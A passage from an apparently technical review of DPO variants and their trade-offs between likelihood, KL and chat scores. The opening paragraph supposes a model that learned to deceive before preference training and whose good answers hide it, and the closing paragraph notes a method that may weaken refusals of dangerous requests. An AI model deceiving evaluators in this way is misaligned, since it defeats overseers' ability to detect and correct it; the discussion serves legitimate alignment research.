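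A low count wouldn't prove that the habit was gone. The researchers would also need to prompt the models in unfamiliar ways and retrain them briefly on examples of the habit, alongside a control model that never had it. If the trained model started using the phrase again after 20 examples, but the control needed 500 to learn it, preference training had only suppressed the habit. The same check would matter for a model that had learned to deceive or to help with dangerous requests before preference training, because good answers to the usual prompts could be misleading.

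## What can restore the missing constraint, and at what cost?

RLHF's KL penalty applies to any response the policy generates, but DPO and the reference-free losses lack this penalty. Developers can add it to DPO, as Song and colleagues did with HyPO, but sampling new responses made their training take six times as long. Methods that need less compute keep the fixed dataset and change the loss. Some keep the probability of the preferred response from falling, others change the reference model, and one derives the loss from a different divergence.

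### Holding up the preferred response

In *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which subtracts a penalty from DPO's margin whenever the preferred response is less likely than it was under the reference:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}} - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)\big]\Big)$$

DPO-Positive is the same as ordinary DPO while the preferred response stays above its reference probability. Once that response falls below it, the upward push on it becomes 1 + λ times as strong as the downward push on the dispreferred response, where λ is the weight of the added penalty. A 72-billion-parameter model trained this way was the first open model to average over 80 percent on the Hugging Face leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks. The training added only about two points, however, because the starting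 model, MoMo-72B, already averaged about 78.5 percent. Pal and colleagues had also built some of their preference pairs from the training questions of those benchmarks.

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang and colleagues added a supervised term to the DPO loss, the preferred response's average negative log-probability per token, multiplied by a coefficient α. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on its own solutions to GSM8K problems. One round of training raised accuracy from 55.6 to 73.1 percent, compared with 61.8 percent without the supervised term.

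Yuan and colleagues found a much smaller gain in chat when they added a supervised term to DPO on Llama-3-8B. They tried five weights between 0.01 and 0.5, and the best, 0.03, raised DPO's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 26.1. The gain was likely smaller because displacement does more harm in mathematics than in chat.

A third approach weakens the push on the dispreferred response. *DPO-Shift* multiplies that response's implicit reward by a factor f, usually a little below 1:

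$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - f\, \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

All three of these losses still need a reference model. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, hold up the preferred response without one. Their loss uses average log-probabilities per token, written ℓ_w and ℓ_l for the two responses. With their settings it is

$$-0.1\,\ell_w \;+\; 0.1\,\operatorname{mean}_{t}\Big[\operatorname{softplus}\big(-\log \pi_\theta(t) - 1.25\big)^{2.5}\Big] \;+\; \max(0,\, 1.5 - \Delta)\;\sigma\big(-2.5(\Delta - 1)\big)$$

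where Δ = ℓ_w − ℓ_l, t runs over the tokens of the dispreferred response, and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) is a smooth version of max(0, z). The first term is a supervised term like ORPO's. The second stops training from making the dispreferred response's tokens extremely unlikely, since many of them are ordinary words in correct grammar. Before weighting, it is 0.14 for a token with probability 0.5 and 21 for a token with probability 0.01. The third term favors a wider gap, but it vanishes completely at a gap of 1.5, when a typical preferred token is about 4.5 times as likely as a typical dispreferred one.

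The earlier example of two policies with the same DPO loss shows how much each change matters. The table uses β = 0.1, λ = 5, α = 1 and f = 0.75. Each response has ten equally likely tokens.

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | DPO | DPO-Positive | DPO with supervised term | DPO-Shift | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −20 | −18 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.69 | 0.69 | 1.92 |
| Policy 1 | −15 | −23 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.81 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
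| Policy 2 | −25 | −33 | 0.31 | 1.70 | 2.81 | 0.43 | 1.38 |

All four repairs give policy 1 a lower loss than policy 2. But under DPO-Shift and SLIME, policy 2 still has a lower loss than the starting model, so training could lower the preferred response's probability. Under DPO-Positive and the supervised term, policy 2 has a higher loss than the starting model.

None of this replaces a KL penalty. Keeping the preferred response's probability from falling doesn't determine where the probability taken from the dispreferred response goes. In the earlier three-response example, the reference gave A and B probabilities of 0.4995 each and C 0.001, and the pairs compared only A and B. Suppose a policy leaves A at 0.4995, lowers B to 0.125 and gives the rest, 0.376, to C. A is four times as likely as B and no less likely than under the reference, so DPO-Positive adds no penalty. Yet the reverse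 KL is 2.05 nats, because C has become so much more likely.

### The trade between likelihood and margin

Protecting the preferred response usually slows the growth of the margin. *DPO-Shift* proves this for a single update, using the gradients g_w and g_l of the two log-probabilities. Compared with DPO, the preferred response's log-probability is higher by an amount proportional to (1 − f)⟨g_w, g_l⟩, and the smoothed share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly changes in proportion to (1 − f)(⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²). For a Llama-3-8B SFT model on UltraFeedback test pairs, the first quantity was positive for 71 percent of pairs and the second was negative for 82 percent.

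The two-parameter example from the discussion of displacement, with g_w = (1, 1) and g_l = (2, 1), makes the trade concrete:

| f | Change in preferred log-probability | Change in dispreferred log-probability | Growth in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

At f = 0.5 the preferred response gains probability, but the model learns nothing about which response is better. Only values of f between 0.5 and 0.67 both raise the preferred response's probability and widen its gap over the rejected response.

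In the full experiments, a small change in f had a large effect on likelihood. With f at 0.95, Llama-3-8B gave the tokens of held-out preferred responses a typical probability of 0.22, compared with 0.05 after DPO. The model's answers improved less clearly. On MT-Bench, DPO scored 6.51, and only three of the ten fixed values of f did better. The best scored 6.74, while f = 0.5 scored 6.12. For Qwen 2 7B, no fixed value beat DPO, although raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 did. DPO-Shift won direct comparisons with DPO more consistently when f was near 1, but the judge saw the dataset's preferred answer and was told to consider how close each response came to it, which favors a method that keeps such answers likely.

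Setting f only slightly above 1, at 1.05, soon made the model write unreadable text. Lowering the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses by the same amount leaves DPO's loss unchanged, but it reduces the loss when f is above 1, so the loss can fall without the model learning any preference.

SLIME's results also leave room for doubt about which part of the loss helps. Afanasyev and Iov trained three small models on UltraFeedback:

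| | Llama 3.2 3B: MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | Qwen3 4B: MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | Gemma 3 4B: MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 4.56 | 7.5 | 5.40 | 32.1 | 4.71 | 7.6 |
| DPO | 4.92 | 11.1 | 5.30 | 39.0 | 5.15 | 11.8 |
| SimPO | 4.22 | 7.6 | 5.72 | 25.8 | 5.03 | 0.7 |
| SLIME | 5.49 | 9.7 | 5.93 | 39.8 | 6.15 | 13.1 |

SLIME led on MT-Bench, but its Arena-Hard scores were within the margin of error of DPO's for all three models. SimPO's collapse to 0.7 on Gemma is weak evidence against reference-free training in general, because Afanasyev and Iov used one SimPO configuration for every model.

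Removing SLIME's supervised term cut Gemma's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, the largest drop of any component. Removing the protection for dispreferred tokens lowered it to 5.74, but keeping that term and changing its exponent from 2.5 to 3 gave an even lower 5.66, so the evidence for including it is weak. Afanasyev and Iov acknowledge that the loss has seven hyperparameters to tune. They attribute SimPO's failures to falling likelihoods but support this with benchmark scores rather than measured probabilities.

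### Updating the reference during training

A different group of repairs keeps DPO's loss and changes what it compares the policy with. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, introduced TR-DPO, short for trust region DPO, which lets the reference follow the policy. In a hard update, the policy's parameters replace the reference's every τ steps. In a soft update, the reference moves part of the way at every step:

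$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

A hard update returns every margin to zero and every pair's weight to 0.5, so pairs that had almost stopped contributing do so again. It also lets the policy drift further in total. Suppose 73 percent of the labels for a pair favor the same response and β is 0.1. DPO's average loss is lowest when the log-probability gap has grown by 10. If the resulting policy then becomes the reference, the minimum shifts by another 10, and after four rounds the gap has grown by 40.

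If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference and reaches the optimum, n rounds multiply the original reference probabilities by exp(nr/β) before rescaling. A single round with β divided by n would give the same policy. Any advantage of repeated rounds over lowering β must therefore come from the path training takes before it reaches an optimum.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the training path affects the result because DPO's loss flattens as margins grow. If the preferred responses have started to lose probability by then, the gradient is too small to do much to reverse the fall, and updating the reference restores some of it. In a toy problem repeated with 100 random seeds, DPO moved part of the probability to responses outside the data, while TR-DPO reduced the share of those responses and made the preferred response more likely. The explanation remains a hypothesis,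 because the reference never affects the direction of a single pair's update. Resetting it can help only by changing the balance between pairs or the timing and size of the updates.

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on helpful and harmless dialogues with several values of β, and GPT-4 graded the answers. DPO and TR-DPO did about equally well at low KL from the SFT model. As KL grew, DPO's answers got worse sooner, while TR-DPO's kept improving and reached a higher peak. The best TR-DPO models were also further from the SFT model, which the researchers accept as long as quality improves.

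The update schedule needs to be chosen carefully. On Reddit summaries, TR-DPO with α = 0.6 won slightly more comparisons with DPO than it lost, but with α = 0.8 it lost 75 percent and won 19 percent. For Llama-3-8B, however, 0.8 was the value that worked. A moving reference also means that developers can no longer compute the reference log-probabilities once before training, as they can with standard DPO.

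On AlpacaEval 2, hard updates raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted score from 18.2 with DPO to 27.7 in the Base setting, and from 40.3 to 42.8 in the Instruct setting. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from the SimPO paper, which probably exaggerates the Base gain. Yuan and colleagues ran DPO themselves in the Base setting and got 24.3, but their TR-DPO model still scored higher, at 31.8.

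Repeatedly updating the reference model can also pass on mistakes. Fu and Xue (*TPMM-DPO*, 2026) studied iterative DPO, in which each round's policy writes new responses and becomes the next reference. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds with 10 percent of the preference labels deliberately reversed. Performance peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They attribute the drop to errors that each reference inherits from the last.

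Their remedy builds the reference from a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far. Training chooses the weights, with a bonus for spreading them across policies. Without the bonus, nearly all the weight went to one policy, and the final model won 63.0 percent of comparisons with the SFT model, compared with 68.4 percent with the best bonus. The method needs a copy of every earlier policy and an extra training step to fit the weights.

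### Using the reference differently for each pair

TR-DPO relaxes the reference for all pairs at once. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the reference fixed and adjust β for each pair, a method they call ε-DPO. At each step they estimate how the log-probability gap would look if β had been slightly smaller or larger. The estimate combines the token scores s of the two models:

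$$\text{smaller } \beta:\; (1+\varepsilon)\,s_\theta - \varepsilon\, s_{\text{ref}} \qquad\quad \text{larger } \beta:\; (1-\varepsilon)\,s_\theta + \varepsilon\, s_{\text{ref}}$$

If the gap grows steadily as β falls, the pair's β becomes β/(1 + ε). If the gap grows steadily as β rises, it becomes β/(1 − ε). Otherwise β stays the same. The batch average becomes the starting β for the next step, so small changes can accumulate. With ε at 0.01, reducing β for every pair in 100 consecutive batches would take it from 0.1 to 0.037.

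With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ε-DPO scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.3 for DPO and 44.7 for SimPO. With Mistral-Instruct, it scored 35.6, against 26.8 for DPO and 32.1 for SimPO, but SimPO remained ahead on Arena-Hard. Lee and colleagues also measured quality at different levels of KL divergence for Gemma 2 2B on dialogues. ε-DPO reached a higher peak quality than DPO, and TR-DPO had a higher KL than ε-DPO at similar quality. These results are consistent with the finding that TR-DPO improves on DPO's trade-off between quality and KL when KL is high, and they suggest that ε-DPO may improve it further.

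ε-DPO needs no extra runs of either model, because DPO already computes the token scores. But computing the reference's part in advance, which Lee and colleagues suggest as a way to save memory, is less practical than for DPO. DPO needs one stored number per response. ε-DPO needs a score for every possible token at every position, or about 26 million numbers for a 200-token response with Llama 3's vocabulary.

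Yuan and colleagues use the reference only where it agrees with the preference label. They replace the reference gap Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref), so a pair that the reference ranks wrongly gets the reference-free loss. They call this method HyPO, but it is unrelated to Song and colleagues' method of the same name, which uses a KL penalty. The change is modest when β is small. For a pair with a reference gap of −20, the starting weight rises from 0.50 to 0.55 at β = 0.01, and to 0.88 at β = 0.1.

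In the main comparison, their method had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score in every setting:

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| TR-DPO | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
| SimPO | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| Conditional reference, with two additions | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

The additions are a fixed target margin and a reference model already trained with SimPO. Without them, the conditional reference scored 28.8 in the Llama-3-Base setting, which is better than DPO but below SimPO. The rule by itself therefore improves on DPO, but this result doesn't show that a partial reference beats having none. The rule adds almost nothing to training time. Its main drawback is that it relies on the labels. When a label is wrong and the reference is right, the rule removes the reference's moderating influence.

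In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, Sun (2026) has the reference model generate a response to each prompt by choosing the most likely token at every step. When the policy gives the dispreferred response a higher log-probability than the preferred one, the loss penalizes the reference model's response in proportion to the gap. Sun abbreviates the method to DPOP, as Pal and colleagues do with DPO-Positive, but DPO-Positive protects the preferred response, whereas Sun's method suppresses the reference model's response.

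The penalty acts on the response that, according to the squeezing account, should gain the lost probability. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 41.8 with DPO, 44.0 with SimPO and 46.4 with the penalty. Gemma-2-9B scored 66.9, 73.1 and 78.2, respectively. The Llama result is less certain because Sun ranked the hyperparameter settings by their scores on the same benchmark, and the fifth-best setting scored below SimPO.

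The trigger also depends on length because it uses total log-probabilities. If the preferred response is much longer than the dispreferred one, the method can heavily penalize the reference's own answer for a difference unrelated to quality.

### Changing the divergence

DPO can also be derived from measures of distance other than the reverse KL, such as other f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of f(t) over responses sampled from the reference model, where t is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. Setting f(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* identifies a property that f must have for the loss to resist displacement.

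If the penalty in the RLHF objective covered only the responses in the training pairs, the same derivation would still produce the DPO loss. Minimizing that loss is therefore compatible with an objective that places no restriction on unseen responses.

Under this weaker objective, some unseen response almost certainly has a reward at least as high as those in the pair, because the pair is only two of an enormous number of responses. Giving that unseen response more probability adds no penalty. Keeping a response from the pair above the ratio t at which f is lowest would therefore raise the penalty without raising the reward. If f has its only minimum at c, and c is at most 1, every response in the pair ends with at most c times its reference probability.

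For the reverse KL, c is 1/e, or about 0.37, so a preferred response with a reference probability of 0.20 would end at 0.074 or less. f must have its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more to avoid forcing this drop. The paper proves that this condition is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. The proof applies to optimal policies, not to what happens during training.

The function f(t) = (log t)²/2 meets the condition, with its minimum at 1. Its loss, SquaredPO, replaces each implicit reward β log t with β(log t)/t, so the margin grows rapidly as the dispreferred response becomes unlikely. With β = 0.01 and the preferred response's probability unchanged, DPO's weight drops to 0.05 once the dispreferred response's log-probability has fallen by 300, while SquaredPO's drops that low after a fall of only 4.3. SquaredPO may therefore limit displacement partly by stopping sooner.

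The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes, updating only a small set of added parameters. The preferred responses still lost probability with SquaredPO, but much less than with DPO. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6 percent kept losing probability in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2 percent under SquaredPO.

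They also compared the summaries with those of the starting model. The table includes χPO, an earlier method that adds a chi-squared term to the KL divergence.

| | Ratio at which f is lowest | Win rate after 1 pass | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.37 | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| χPO | 0.57 | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

The order after four passes fits the theory. SquaredPO avoided the decline, but it never did much better than the model it started from. The researchers used standard DPO settings, and tuning might change this result.

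### Which repairs have evidence beyond chat scores?

A repair could raise chat scores while doing nothing for the abilities and behavior that a constraint is supposed to protect. Most of the evidence can't rule this out:

| Repair | What the main tests measured |
|---|---|
| DPO-Positive | Benchmarks related to its training data |
| DPO with a supervised term | Reasoning tasks it trained on; chat |
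| DPO-Shift | Chat; probability of preferred responses |
| SLIME | Chat |
| TR-DPO | Chat, dialogue and summaries; KL |
| ε-DPO | Chat and dialogue; KL |
| Conditional reference | Chat; six tests of earlier abilities |
| Sun's penalty | Chat |
| SquaredPO | Summaries and chat; probability of preferred responses |

Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested TR-DPO on a mixture of other tasks and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, but their main claims are based on the tests in the table. Yuan's 2026 experiment with length-normalized DPO is also relevant to the use of a supervised term. In that experiment, accuracy fell by 30 points on a categorizing task the model wasn't trained on.

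The fullest comparison with the starting model comes from Yuan and colleagues. They conclude that the conditional reference maintains or improves performance, and its average over six benchmarks did rise in every setting. Mathematics is an exception. These are the GSM8K scores:

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.6 | 44.1 | 50.3 | 74.8 |
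| DPO | 31.5 | 41.6 | 54.7 | 73.5 |
| SimPO | 35.0 | 39.8 | 50.4 | 71.3 |
| Conditional reference | 31.8 | 40.6 | 49.7 | 70.3 |

The conditional reference scored below the starting model in all four settings and lowest of the three methods in both Llama settings. Gains on science questions and TruthfulQA raised the average. Scores also differ much less between methods than between studies. DPO lowered Llama-3-Instruct's score by 1.3 points here but by 19 points in the SimPO paper, so the details of training can matter more than the method used to restore the constraint.

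Sun's method could make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The reference model's most likely answer to such a request may be a refusal, and the penalty would lower the probability of that refusal whenever the policy ranked the pair wrongly. Sun leaves to future work how the penalty affects safety and when the reference model's own answer should be penalized.
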